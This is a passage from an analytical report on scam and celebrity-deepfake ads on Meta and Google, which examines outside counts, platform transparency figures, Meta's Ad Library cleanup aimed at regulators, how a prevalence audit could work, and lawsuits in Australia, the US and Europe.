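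Other rejections had little to do with the ad's content. Meta told a Slovenian group that its report linked to the entire ad library instead of to one ad. The group wrote back to deny this, and Meta took the ad down. Google at first didn't recognise the law that BEUC cited against a Czech-language loan ad. It removed the ad a month after the report, once BEUC had sent a link to the law. An ordinary user would probably have given up in both cases.

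Meta's removal rate was much higher than in the Polish test, but this isn't good evidence that Meta improved, because the ads, countries and reporters were all different, and consumer organisations know how to write a legal complaint. In another test that BEUC cites, the German consumer federation vzbv reported 60 ads across 13 platforms in 2025. The platforms removed 28 and left 25 up.

### Reporting celebrity deepfakes in bulk

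The evidence closest to celeb-bait is one person's experience, not a controlled test. Investigate Europe's *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law* quotes Auer, a staff member at an Austrian trusted flagger, who had found tens of thousands of ads with well-known figures, including an AI-generated video of the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius. Meta often took ads down within days when she reported a handful, but when she sent larger batches, it stopped responding or claimed that the material was unavailable, although she could see that it was still online.

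Meta accepts only 20 links per report from a trusted flagger, so reporting 10,000 ads would take 500 reports. If Auer's experience is typical, Meta responds worse to people who try to report whole campaigns than small tests would suggest.

People whose faces appear in the ads may also struggle to get help from their employers. According to the EBU (2026), the alliance of European public broadcasters, platforms often refuse reports from media organisations, on the ground that an organisation can't act for its own journalists. Many of these ads vanish within 24 hours and return later, so the journalist has little time to report them personally.

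The European Commission wants Meta to make it easy to report large numbers of suspected scam ads. Meta had promised a two-click tool for reporting illegal content, and the Commission made that promise legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026). Easier reporting should bring in more reports, but CERT Polska submitted 122 reports without difficulty, and Meta left 106 of the ads up.

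## Outside counts and platform transparency reports

A test ad shows how a platform treated one ad. Finding out how common scam ads are requires a count, and nobody who publishes one sees every scam ad. Regulators, campaigners and security companies can count only the scam ads that got through, while platforms publish the number they blocked or removed but not the number they missed.

### Ads from unlicensed firms

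During one week in November 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) searched Meta's platforms for ads promoting currency trading and contracts for difference, which are complex bets on price movements. Reuters reported that the FCA found 1,052 such ads from advertisers it had not authorised to promote these products.

The FCA counted ads from unlicensed advertisers, not impersonation ads. Some of the advertisers may have been real foreign brokers without British permission, and the review doesn't show how many of the ads used a celebrity. The share of ads that were illegal is also unknown, because Meta didn't answer when Reuters asked how many ads of this type it carried. The illegal ads would be more than half of the total if Meta carried 2,000 that week, but about 2% if it carried 50,000.

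More tellingly, 56% of the ads, about 590, came from advertisers the FCA had already flagged to Meta. Meta didn't need a better classifier to know about these advertisers, although some may have returned through new accounts. A second review in December again found that a few repeat offenders had placed most of the illegal ads. Meta replied that it acts on the vast majority of reports within days and doesn't ignore the FCA's. It would help to know when the FCA sent its warnings, since one sent the day before the November review would be much weaker evidence of inaction than one sent in the summer.

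Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, alleged that 58% of the cryptocurrency ads and landing pages in a "preliminary analysis" broke Meta's rules or were potentially scams. The judge summarised the allegation in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms, Inc. (No 3)* (2024). In that summary, the judge didn't say who did the analysis, how many ads they reviewed or how they chose them.

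The ACCC cites the 58% figure as evidence of what Meta had known since at least January 2018. From January to June of that year, Meta banned all ads for cryptocurrency trading platforms. If the reviewers applied that ban, they would have counted an honest exchange's ad as a violation. The figure covers much more than celeb-bait ads, which are the subject of the ACCC's lawsuit.

### Searches for a name

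Reset Tech, a digital rights group, searched Meta's ad library over two weeks in July and August 2025 for ads that mentioned Barclays, HSBC or Revolut. It classed 51.1% of 2,913 ads as likely scams, meaning they had at least three warning signs, such as an impossible return, a suspicious web address or a fake endorsement. Some presumably posed as the bank, but the total also includes credit offers and fake government support schemes, so only part of it concerns impersonation.

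Meta called the criteria subjective and said Reset Tech had not verified that any of the ads was a scam. The criteria do require judgment, and without a test on ads known to be honest, it's hard to tell how many legitimate ads would show three warning signs. But proving fraud usually requires a victim or an undercover purchase, which no one could obtain for each of thousands of ads.

Meta also said that the suspected scams reached far fewer people than the legitimate ads, and took this as proof that its systems limit the distribution of scams. It was relying on the same classification it had just called unreliable. Scam ads may also have a small reach because scammers divide their budgets among many short-lived ads. Reset Tech estimated that Meta could carry 29,068 scam ads naming the three banks in a year. Each ad would average only about 1,800 exposures in Britain and the EU, but together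 they would have 53.6 million.

A similar count by Fenimore Harper, a media research firm, was clearly about impersonation. It found that 43% of Meta ads about the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, were fakes, according to Which?'s *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease*. The scammers spent £21,000 in a month on more than 250 ads, which reached up to 891,834 people.

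Searches like these produce high percentages partly because few honest advertisers use the name. If 250 fakes were 43% of the total, there were only about 580 ads about Starmer. Another 500 genuine ads would have cut the share of fakes to about 23% without reducing the number of fakes. The percentage is useful for judging whether to trust an ad with Starmer in it, but it can't be applied to ads in general.

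### Following known scam accounts

Other counts are by account instead of by name. *Verified scams*, by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, identified 170 Facebook accounts that had Meta's blue verification badge and had placed more than 67,000 fraudulent ads in Europe in the first quarter of 2026, an average of more than four ads per account per day. Scammers had hacked some of the accounts and set up others in the names of athletes, politicians or actors. The ads used images of more than 150 famous people, many of whom had recently died, and led to fake interviews that promoted unauthorised investment platforms.

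Accounts get the badge through a paid subscription that requires an official photo ID, or through an older free scheme for prominent people. Yet accounts in the names of the footballers Pedro Neto and Arthur Theate had subscription badges, and representatives of both men told Maldita.es that neither has a Facebook account. The accounts also looked established, with an average of more than 57,000 followers, and 88% were over a year old. A classifier that treats account age and follower count as signs of legitimacy would probably have given them lower risk scores. But Meta's transparency pages showed that people in countries such as Vietnam and Estonia were running accounts that advertised in several other countries at once.

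The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, studied ads aimed at people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. It estimated that 30 of the most active scam accounts received 215 million views in a year, nearly three-quarters of them from users aged 65 or over (Alliance for Retired Americans, *Social Media Platform Meta Made Millions from Fraudulent Medicare Ads*, 2026). Many of the ads used deepfakes of people such as Oprah Winfrey and Donald Trump. Others may have impersonated no one and only promised money or groceries.

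Because CCDH chose the most active accounts, its results can't be scaled up to all advertisers. They are better evidence of how long Meta tolerates repeat offenders. All About Cookies' *Meta Made $14.3 Million From Facebook Medicare Scam Ads That Hit Seniors* reports that Meta had removed an average of 151 ads from each scam advertiser and let it continue advertising. One advertiser, Golden Help For All, had 1,335 violations. In another case, Meta removed 48 of 86 nearly identical ads that used the same video and left the other 38 running.

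Meta replied that scammers use "increasingly sophisticated tactics" and pointed to the number of scam ads it had removed, but reusing a video that Meta has already taken down 48 times isn't sophisticated. Google's image moderation system applies each decision to near-identical ads, and the same method would probably have caught the other 38 ads.

The Tech Transparency Project, another watchdog, focused on deepfakes. It found 63 scam advertisers that had run more than 150,000 political ads and spent $49 million, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025). Their ads used fake videos of politicians and Elon Musk to promote government benefits that didn't exist. Meta disabled some of the accounts, but often only after they had spent large sums. Meta declined to answer the group's questions, but said in a statement to The New York Times, reproduced in Tech Transparency Project's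 *Broken Promises*, that it enforces its rules vigorously.

| Count | How the ads were chosen | Result | Impersonation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Currency and similar ads in one week | 1,052 unauthorised ads | Not measured |
| ACCC allegation | Cryptocurrency ads, selection unknown | 58% broke rules or were potential scams | Not measured |
| Reset Tech | Ads naming three banks | 51.1% likely scams | Partly |
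| Fenimore Harper | Ads about Keir Starmer | 43% fake | Yes |
| Maldita.es | 170 verified accounts | 67,000 ads in three months | Yes |
| CCDH | 30 very active Medicare scam accounts | 215 million views in a year | Partly |
| Tech Transparency Project | 63 advertisers using deepfakes | 150,000 ads, $49 million spent | Yes |

Together, these counts show that many celeb-bait ads got through Meta's ad review in 2025 and 2026, often from advertisers that Meta had already caught or been warned about. None of the counts gives the share of all ads on Meta that are scams.

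### Estimates of total exposure

In a broader estimate for the banking app Revolut, Juniper Research calculated that people in the UK saw scam ads 95 billion times in 2025 on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X and LinkedIn, according to The Independent's *95 billion scam adverts shown to Britons on social media last year*. That is nearly four a day per person, about the same as the worldwide average implied by Meta's internal estimate of 15 billion daily views. The agreement may not mean much, because Juniper's report also cites leaked material. Revolut also has an interest in drawing attention to the platforms' role, since British banks often have to refund victims.

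Converting revenue into views is also risky. CCDH estimated that Meta earned $14.3 million from the Medicare scam ads. If that covers the same 215 million views, advertisers paid about $67 per thousand views, roughly 50 times the average implied by Meta's internal figures. American pensioners are expensive to advertise to, and many of the world's scam ads may run where advertising is cheap, which could explain part of the gap. But a gap this large also suggests that Meta's internal estimates of revenue and views may not cover the same ads.

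Other counts start with the victims. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined, according to Reuters stories republished by the Pulitzer Prizes. Police in Singapore traced more than 90% of social media fraud victims to Facebook or Instagram. Meta's own safety staff estimated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of successful scams in the United States.

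Cloaking can't distort these figures, because the victims have already found out what was behind the ad. But the figures include scams that didn't involve an ad, such as fake listings on Facebook Marketplace. Meta's services would also account for a large share of victims even with average enforcement, because so many people use them.

### What the platforms publish

In 2025 Meta took down over 159 million scam ads, and in 92% of cases it acted before receiving a report, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). People may still have seen those ads before Meta removed them. One ad in CCDH's study, a fake Trump offer of a grocery card, ran for about 21 hours and reached at least 200,000 people before Meta took it down. The 92% would include that ad if nobody reported it.

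Google removed 602 million ads in 2025 for the violations it most closely associates with scams and suspended 4 million accounts for scam-related activity. Its report for that year has no separate figure for impersonation, though Google gave one for 2024. A team of more than 100 experts had worked on countermeasures against ads that impersonated public figures, including a policy change that let Google suspend the advertisers behind them. Google suspended more than 700,000 accounts and said reports of such ads fell by 90%. It didn't say how many reports there had been, so the number that remained is unknown.

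Google and Meta sell different kinds of ads and define scams differently, and an advertiser can submit the same text as one ad or as a hundred. These totals therefore do not show that Google removes about four times as many scam ads as Meta.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including TikTok, Facebook and YouTube, to publish reports on their moderation twice a year. Meta now publishes its other integrity reports twice a year to match. Under the Act, platforms must disclose information such as the notices they receive, the content they remove and the error rates of their automated tools. The Act doesn't require them to estimate how many scam ads users still see.

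Debunk.org, a Lithuanian centre and one of the Act's trusted flaggers, got Meta to take down 26,255 Facebook pages in 2025 for fraud, illegal gambling and impersonation of public authorities. The centre estimated that these pages had run about 5.9 million ads, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026).

That is about 225 ads per page, which suggests that reporting pages works much better than reporting ads one by one. Meta's figures imply that it removed about 13 million scam ads in 2025 after someone reported them. If that total includes all the ads removed through Debunk.org's reports, this one small organisation accounted for nearly half of it. But Meta may well have counted them differently, and not all of them were scam ads.

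### Why removals cannot show how much gets through

The number of removals depends on both how many scam ads people submit and how many the platform catches. The table shows invented figures for three years.

| Year | Scam ads submitted | Share caught | Removed | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 80% | 80 million | 20 million |
| 2 | 200 million | 70% | 140 million | 60 million |
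| 3 | 50 million | 90% | 45 million | 5 million |

In year 2 the platform could report 75% more removals, although three times as many scams got through. Year 3 was by far the safest for users and had the fewest removals.

Real totals have the same ambiguity. Google reported blocking or removing 8.3 billion ads in 2025, up from 5.1 billion in 2024, and attributed part of the rise to scammers' use of generative AI, according to Shopifreaks' *Google blocked a record 8.3 billion ads in 2025* (2026). Over the same period, the number of ads it restricted by limiting where they could run fell from 9.1 billion to 4.8 billion, according to the advertising agency StubGroup. The combined total fell from 14.2 billion to 13.1 billion. Google may have caught more bad ads, or it may have blocked ads it would previously have restricted.

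Removals can even rise because a platform is lenient. Banning Golden Help For All after its first violation would have added one ad to Meta's total, but because Meta let the account continue, it could add more than 1,300. Meta also removes accounts that have not yet harmed anyone. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which Meta disabled because scammers would probably have used them later. Disabling them was worthwhile, but the number mainly reflects how easily someone could create accounts.

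Comparing ads removed with ad views is equally misleading. Suppose the figure of 15 billion daily views is correct. If each scam ad gets 1,800 views, as in Reset Tech's estimate, users would have seen about 3 billion different scam ads in a year, many times more than the 159 million Meta removed. If each gets 200,000, like the fake Trump offer, they would have seen about 27 million, far fewer than Meta removed. The number of removals is consistent with either total, and choosing between them would require data on how views are distributed across ads.

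Error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta reported in March 2026 that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 puts enforcement precision on Facebook at about 91%, so roughly nine in every 100 removals were mistakes. Both figures can be true because Meta leaves most content up. Neither is specific to ads.

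### Falling user reports

Meta prefers to measure its progress by user reports. In November 2025 it announced that reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. A month later, Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reported a fall of more than 50% in 15 months, and at the end of December a spokesman said the fall was 50% in a year. These figures are roughly consistent, since a steady decline of 58% over 18 months would mean about 51% over 15 months and 44% over 12. But Meta gave only percentages, so outsiders can't tell how many reports it still receives.

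The most favourable figure for celeb-bait is from August 2026, when Meta said user reports involving the most frequently impersonated celebrities had dropped by over 80%. Much of this drop is plausibly real, given the expansion of face matching. But in the same passage, Meta says scammers have moved on to impersonating doctors, military personnel, humanitarian workers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check.

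If scammers replaced 80 of every 100 ads featuring the best-known celebrities with ads featuring local doctors, reports about those celebrities could fall by 80% with no change in the number of scam ads. Total reports might also fall, because fewer viewers would know that the doctor had never endorsed the product. Elsewhere in its report, in a discussion of other kinds of fraud, Meta warns that platforms can't rely on user reports alone because people often don't realise they are looking at a scam. The warning applies just as well to ads featuring unfamiliar doctors.

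### How Meta cleaned up its Ad Library

Most outside counts depend on Meta's Ad Library, the public database of its ads. Internal documents in the Reuters stories republished by the Pulitzer Prizes show that in 2024 Meta began to manage what people found there.

Regulators in Japan were upset about the large number of scam ads, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser. Its staff noticed that Japanese officials were searching the company's ad library as a "simple test" of how well it was dealing with scams.

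The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from the library and from Meta's platforms. The documents describe the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

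Within a few months, the staff found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days of the exercise. A prominent Japanese legislator, Fumiaki Kobayashi, told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not impose the verification rule.

Meta then added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, which it used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Staff built keyword lists for each country to "mimic what regulators may search for". They also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid ads that Meta had already blocked. When an ad appeared in a new search, Meta's systems checked it against the rules again. Managers proposed eventually abolishing keyword search, but Meta decided against it because it feared how regulators would react.

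Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that removing scam ads is not misleading, because Meta deletes them from its whole system and not just from the search results. He said Meta's teams check the library regularly because fewer scam ads there mean fewer on the platform.

Stone is right that each deletion protected people, but his last claim holds only if the searches are representative. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads and the regulator's usual keywords find 2,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 2,000, the regulator sees a fall of 100%, while the real fall is 20%. The people who see the other 8,000 ads are no safer, and the regulator may think the problem is solved.

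The second check also bears on how much Meta could have detected, because it gave the company another chance to catch ads that had passed its filters. Meta ran this check on ads that someone had searched for in the library. There may be good reasons not to recheck every ad all the time, such as cost, but a search for an ad is not evidence that it is more dangerous to users.

The effect on outside researchers depends on how they choose their ads. Searches for banks, politicians or celebrities are the most vulnerable, because Meta tried to imitate those searches. Reset Tech's and Fenimore Harper's results were high and might have been higher without the cleaning, though they may also include honest ads misclassified as scams. Counts that follow accounts, like Maldita.es's, are less exposed, but a researcher who finds those accounts through keyword searches will still miss some.

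Trends are less reliable than single counts because a regulator that repeats the same search every month can't tell whether scams have become rarer or Meta has learned its keywords. Researchers should vary their search terms, and they should save what they find immediately, since a search may lead Meta to remove the ad. Taiwan reports large falls in scam ads since it required verification. It scans Meta's ads with its own AI system, which Meta would presumably find harder to anticipate than a list of names.

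Counts outside Europe are also incomplete because, according to Maldita.es, the library stops listing ads shown there once they are inactive. A scam ad that runs for only a day may never appear in a count that begins the following week.

### What a prevalence audit would need

Meta already estimates the prevalence of other kinds of harmful content by labeling samples of content for violations, as its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains. It used this method to put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The overview of that report has no equivalent figure for scam ads. Meta says its enforcement reports give the public the same data it uses internally, but the public learned of its staff's internal estimates of scam ad views and revenue only from leaks.

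Scam ads are harder to label than ads containing nudity. A reviewer can see nudity in the picture, but whether an endorsement is fake depends on the celebrity's consent and on a landing page that may be hidden. An audit of scam ads is therefore more expensive, but still possible.

An auditor would need a random sample of ad views from the platform's own logs, including views of ads it later removed. Sampling views instead of ads would weight each ad by how often it was shown. The auditor should draw the sample without warning, so that the platform can't clean the logs first. For each ad, the auditor would also need the landing page as an ordinary user saw it, preferably captured at the time of the view, since the scammer may have changed the page within hours.

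An auditor shouldn't rely only on the platform's own rules to define a scam. An audit that used Meta's policies would have missed most of the scams that Singapore police reported to the company. The auditor should also report impersonation separately from unlicensed finance and misleading products, which most existing counts don't do.

The sample would have to be large but feasible. If 1% of ad views are scams, a random sample of 10,000 views would contain about 100, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. If celeb-bait accounts for only 0.05% of views, the same sample would contain about five cases, and auditors would need 200,000 views to find about 100. They could reduce the work by sampling suspicious ads more heavily and correcting for this in the estimate.

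Labelling errors would matter more than sample size. If 1% of ad views are of scams, and reviewers wrongly label 1% of honest ads as scams, the audit will report a rate of nearly 2%. Meta has had this problem with other content. Its measured prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook rose in 2024 after it trained reviewers to label more accurately. An auditor would therefore have to test the reviewers on ads already known to be scams or honest, and use the same method every year.

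The auditor would also need a sample of blocked ads, and the scores of the ads that got through, to judge the threshold as well as the classifier. The blocked ads would show how many honest businesses the platform had stopped. The scores would show how many of the scams had scored like ordinary ads, and how many the platform had suspected but run anyway.

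## What courts and the Oversight Board have found

Courts can order a company to hand over the scores and logs that outside researchers never see, so a trial could show why particular scam ads got through. But so far, judges have mostly decided only whether lawsuits over scam ads may continue. At that stage, a judge usually assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a remedy. Meta can therefore lose such a ruling without having done what the plaintiff alleges, or win for reasons unrelated to how well it screens ads.

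### Australia's case over 245 ads

The Australian lawsuit is the one most directly about celeb-bait. The ACCC sued Meta in 2022, alleging that the company had itself misled Facebook users and had knowingly taken part in the scammers' deception. A judge struck out the regulator's statement of claim in August 2024. The ACCC then rewrote it so that every alleged breach rests on one of 245 cryptocurrency ads. Meta asked the court to strike out the new version too, but Justice Abraham refused in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

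The ACCC argues that Meta targeted the ads, gave users assurances and failed to adopt "reasonable safeguards" or attach warnings, and that this led people to believe the celebrity backed the scheme. It says any one of these safeguards would have prevented celeb-bait ads or greatly reduced their number, making each of the 245 ads less likely to appear. It doesn't claim that Meta needed all of them.

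Meta argued that the ACCC had to link each safeguard to each ad. If, for example, one safeguard would have stopped 40% of ads with these features, about 98 of the 245 would never have run, but nobody could say which 98. Meta's approach would make the effect of almost any general precaution impossible to prove. Abraham accepted the ACCC's reasoning as sufficient for a trial, without deciding whether any of the safeguards would have worked.

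Meta also complained that it didn't understand the term "celeb-bait" and that "reasonable" was ill-defined. The judge pointed out that Meta had already answered the regulator's formal questions about similarly defined ads. Meta had also not objected to the word "reasonable" in its first application. Its lawyers explained that the point ranked too low among its arguments.

The harder dispute is about what Meta knew. The ACCC argues that Meta knew it had a continuing problem with celeb-bait, and knew the content of each ad because its review system had processed it. It doesn't allege that any employee had seen the 245 ads and recognised them as misleading. On the ACCC's theory, Meta would have the necessary knowledge even of an ad that its classifier had scored as harmless. Meta replies that the law requires it to have known, when each ad ran, that the ad was misleading. The ACCC admitted that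 its theory was somewhat novel, and Abraham left the question for trial.

### Section 230 and the Forrest case

In the United States, plaintiffs usually have to overcome Section 230 first. Under this 1996 law, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided, including paid ads. A service loses this protection for content it helped create or develop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, asks whether the service "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal.

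If Section 230 blocks every claim, courts cannot make the platform compensate victims, so it has less to gain from banning scammers.

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta in California over scam ads that used his face. In June 2024 a federal judge let his case go ahead despite Section 230. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes a later ruling in which the court took the Forrest decision to mean that optimising an ad's appearance to attract viewers could be enough to lose Section 230 protection. That is a broad reading, since Meta's system optimises a great many ads, both honest and fraudulent.

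### When an AI tool helps create the ad

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg reached opposite decisions in two cases about "pump-and-dump" schemes. In these schemes, promoters persuade people to buy a cheap stock, then sell their own shares at the inflated price.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* were investors who had seen ads in which Kevin O'Leary of the television show *Shark Tank*, or the Bank of America executive Savita Subramanian, seemed to invite them to a stock-tip group. They alleged that scammers had used three Meta tools, which the law professor Rebecca Tushnet describes in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*. Flexible Format picks the images and layout likely to perform best. Dynamic Creative recombines pictures, text and sound that the advertiser supplies. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and make new images.

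Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta if, as the investors alleged, its software had generated some of the false statements. His example was the promise of a "proven system", which Advantage+ had suggested to the Reuters reporter who tested it. He reasoned that Meta had created such language, even if scammers had inspired it.

The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used in ads without permission. They argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Judge Seeborg dismissed their claims because the scammers alone had chosen to fake the endorsements, and Meta's tools for distributing ads were content-neutral.

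Under the rough test these rulings suggest, Section 230 protects Meta if a scammer uploads a finished deepfake and Meta finds the people most likely to click on it, but not if the scammer types in a question about returns and Meta's tool adds a false promise. A tool that only crops the picture or adds a button to join a WhatsApp group is a less clear case. It adds no lie, but on the broad reading of Forrest it might still contribute to the fraud by making the ad more effective.

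The test divides responsibility oddly, because a targeting system that shows a fake to 100,000 receptive people may do far more damage than a text tool that rewrites one sentence. It follows from the wording of Section 230, which is about who created the content. Under it, plaintiffs would also have the difficult task of proving that scammers used the tool and that its additions were false. Meta's logs could settle this, but an outsider can't tell from an ad who wrote it.

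*Suddeth* continued after the March ruling. In August, Meta again invoked Section 230 to seek dismissal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). At a hearing that month in what appears to be the same case, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

### Whether a company knows what its software has reviewed

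In *Bouck*, the investors had to get past Section 230 and also show that Meta knew about the particular fraud they accused it of aiding and abetting. Under California law, general awareness that scammers use Facebook isn't enough.

Seeborg decided that a jury could infer this knowledge from Meta's review of the ads, because they were "facially ridiculous". One ad claimed that a senior Bank of America strategist was giving away stock tips on WhatsApp, with daily returns several times what US shares usually earn in a year. "Even a cursory look would warrant suspicion," he wrote. Meta responded that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this response "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software.

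Tushnet objects that Meta had no specific knowledge, and that the ruling penalises a company for using automated review rather than no review. Goldman thinks the judge moved too quickly past the question of when a machine "knows" something.

Their criticism is right about knowledge, but the judge was also partly right. An absurd ad that passes review is good evidence of poor screening, though only the classifier's score for the ad could show whether the classifier missed the fraud or Meta tolerated the risk.

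Seeborg also let the investors' negligence claim continue. Negligence may suit these cases better than aiding and abetting, because a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care without first deciding whether screening an ad with software means the company knew about it. A negligence standard would also reward good screening, whereas a rule that treats all screened ads as known to the company could discourage screening.

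### Why the Bouck plaintiffs still lost

Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June 2026 because of the argument that had got the investors past Section 230. They had said that Meta helped write false statements that led them to buy a stock. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars most large class actions under state law over false statements connected with buying or selling listed securities, including this one.

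The plaintiffs tried to avoid this by arguing that the ads had only drawn them into the groups and were not material to their decision to buy. Seeborg replied that if the ads didn't matter to the purchase, their claims failed anyway. The plaintiffs could in theory sue under federal securities law, but Goldman expects they won't because it requires much more detailed allegations.

Two similar cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, were also dismissed in July. The investors in those cases had alleged nearly $30 million in losses, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. None of the three dismissals included a finding that Meta had screened the ads adequately or that its tools had played no part in the fraud.

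The 1998 Act may not be an obstacle for most celeb-bait cases, which involve a fake trading platform or a cryptocurrency wallet rather than shares listed on an exchange. A class action from September 2026 could test this. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports that three users followed ads on Facebook or Instagram to WhatsApp groups, sent money or cryptocurrency to the scammers' wallets and then could not withdraw it. The users allege that Meta takes part in the "creation, placement, and targeting" of scam ads, and the claim about creation matters most after *Bouck* and *Suddeth*.

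### What Meta promised its users

Another way around Section 230 is to sue over Meta's own promises. Christopher Calise lost about $49 on a car assembly kit advertised on Facebook and sued Meta in 2021 with other users. Their case is about dubious sellers rather than celebrity impersonation, but it could matter to victims of any scam ad.

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit revived the plaintiffs' contract claims but rejected their others. The court held that if Meta showed that it intended to bind itself to act against scam ads, it took on a duty "separate from its status as a publisher", as quoted by Courthouse News. A trial judge then had to decide whether Meta had made such a promise. In its terms of service, Meta says it will "take appropriate action", such as removing content or disabling an account.

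In September 2025 the trial judge let the contract claims proceed. The users alleged that Meta courted scam advertisers, told employees to ignore known scam accounts and let banned scammers return, and the judge thought this could breach the promise. The judge also refused to apply a clause capping damages at a very low sum. Goldman argues in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions* that the wording may only describe what Meta is free to do, and that no self-service ad platform can keep out every scam.

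Six months later, in *Bouck*, Seeborg came close to Goldman's view. He read Meta's terms as imposing duties on users but stating only aspirations for Meta, and dismissed the contract claim. Two judges in the same federal district court have therefore reached opposite conclusions about what Meta's terms commit it to do.

The Ninth Circuit may resolve the disagreement, since the trial judge in *Calise* allowed Meta to seek an early appeal. Meta relies on what it calls a "clear" and "unambiguous" disclaimer of responsibility for other people's content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. The users respond that a disclaimer can't excuse Meta if it knowingly let scammers stay for profit, according to Dinzeo's *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims* (2026). The dispute was still before the court on 5 August, when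 the advertising watchdog Check My Ads filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026).

Even if the users win completely, the effect on future ads might be limited, because Meta wrote the promise and can presumably replace it with a weaker one.

### Suits by governments and consumer groups

The public authorities that have sued Meta rely less on individual victims' stories. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and the County of Santa Clara followed in May 2026 under California's false advertising and unfair competition laws. The county alleges that Meta told the public it fought scams "aggressively" and removed violating content "as soon as we become aware of it", while limiting how much revenue its enforcement teams could cost the company.

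This approach makes good use of the leaked documents. If the county only has to show that Meta's statements about its own work were false, it doesn't have to prove which scam ads Meta could have caught. Section 230 should also be a weaker defence, because Meta's press statements are its own content. The county also claims that Meta's AI tools help create scam ads. Meta called the county's claims misleading and said it would fight them, according to KTVU's *Santa Clara County sues Meta, alleging tech giant profited from scam ads*.

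The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, DC, a few weeks before the county did. *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit* (Winters, 2026), written for the federation, says Meta wants the case dismissed partly because everyone with a Facebook account has accepted terms that, in Meta's view, rule out this suit in the local court. Meta has also invoked Section 230, and the federation replied in July that the law does not grant "sweeping immunity", as MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports.

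Rhode Island sued Meta on 22 October 2026 under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta offered scammers design help, targeting and analytics, and knew which consumers were most likely to respond. Horwitz and Paul report that the state wants a court to make Meta pay a penalty for each violation, repay consumers, give up the money it made from the ads and change its practices. Meta's spokesman complained that the attorney general had refused to discuss the company's protections and had hired an outside law firm to "concoct" the case.

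Disgorgement could change Meta's incentives even if it paid victims little. In the earlier threshold model, a platform that bore 10% of the harm never gained by banning an advertiser who might be honest. If it also expected to lose all its revenue from advertisers who proved to be scammers, its ban threshold would be 75%. A company would expect to lose less than that because it might win in court, as Meta often has so far. In June 2026, for example, a federal judge threw out a suit over fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

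In November a new kind of plaintiff, a maker of horse and pet grooming tools, sued over ads that used pictures from its website to sell counterfeits, according to Law360's *Meta Ads Lifted Images For Knockoff Products, Suit Says*. Image matching might catch those ads more easily than celeb-bait, since the manufacturer can show which pictures it owns.

### Europe

European celebrities sued earlier and got practical results. Martin Lewis, a British consumer journalist, sued Facebook for defamation in 2018 over fake ads. He dropped the case the next year after the company agreed to give £3 million to an anti-scam project and add a button in Britain for reporting scam ads. In November 2019 an Amsterdam court ordered Facebook to keep fake Bitcoin ads featuring the television producer John de Mol off its platforms or pay penalties. The court rejected Facebook's argument that it was a neutral intermediary,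 finding that it played too active a role in selling ads.

Scammers used deepfakes of the doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen to advertise weight-loss products. In an interim ruling in March 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt, Germany, held that once someone has notified Meta of one such ad, Meta must look for and block nearly identical ones without waiting for another notice. The court did not require Meta to recognise the first fake by itself. Review software is well suited to this limited duty because it is good at finding copies.

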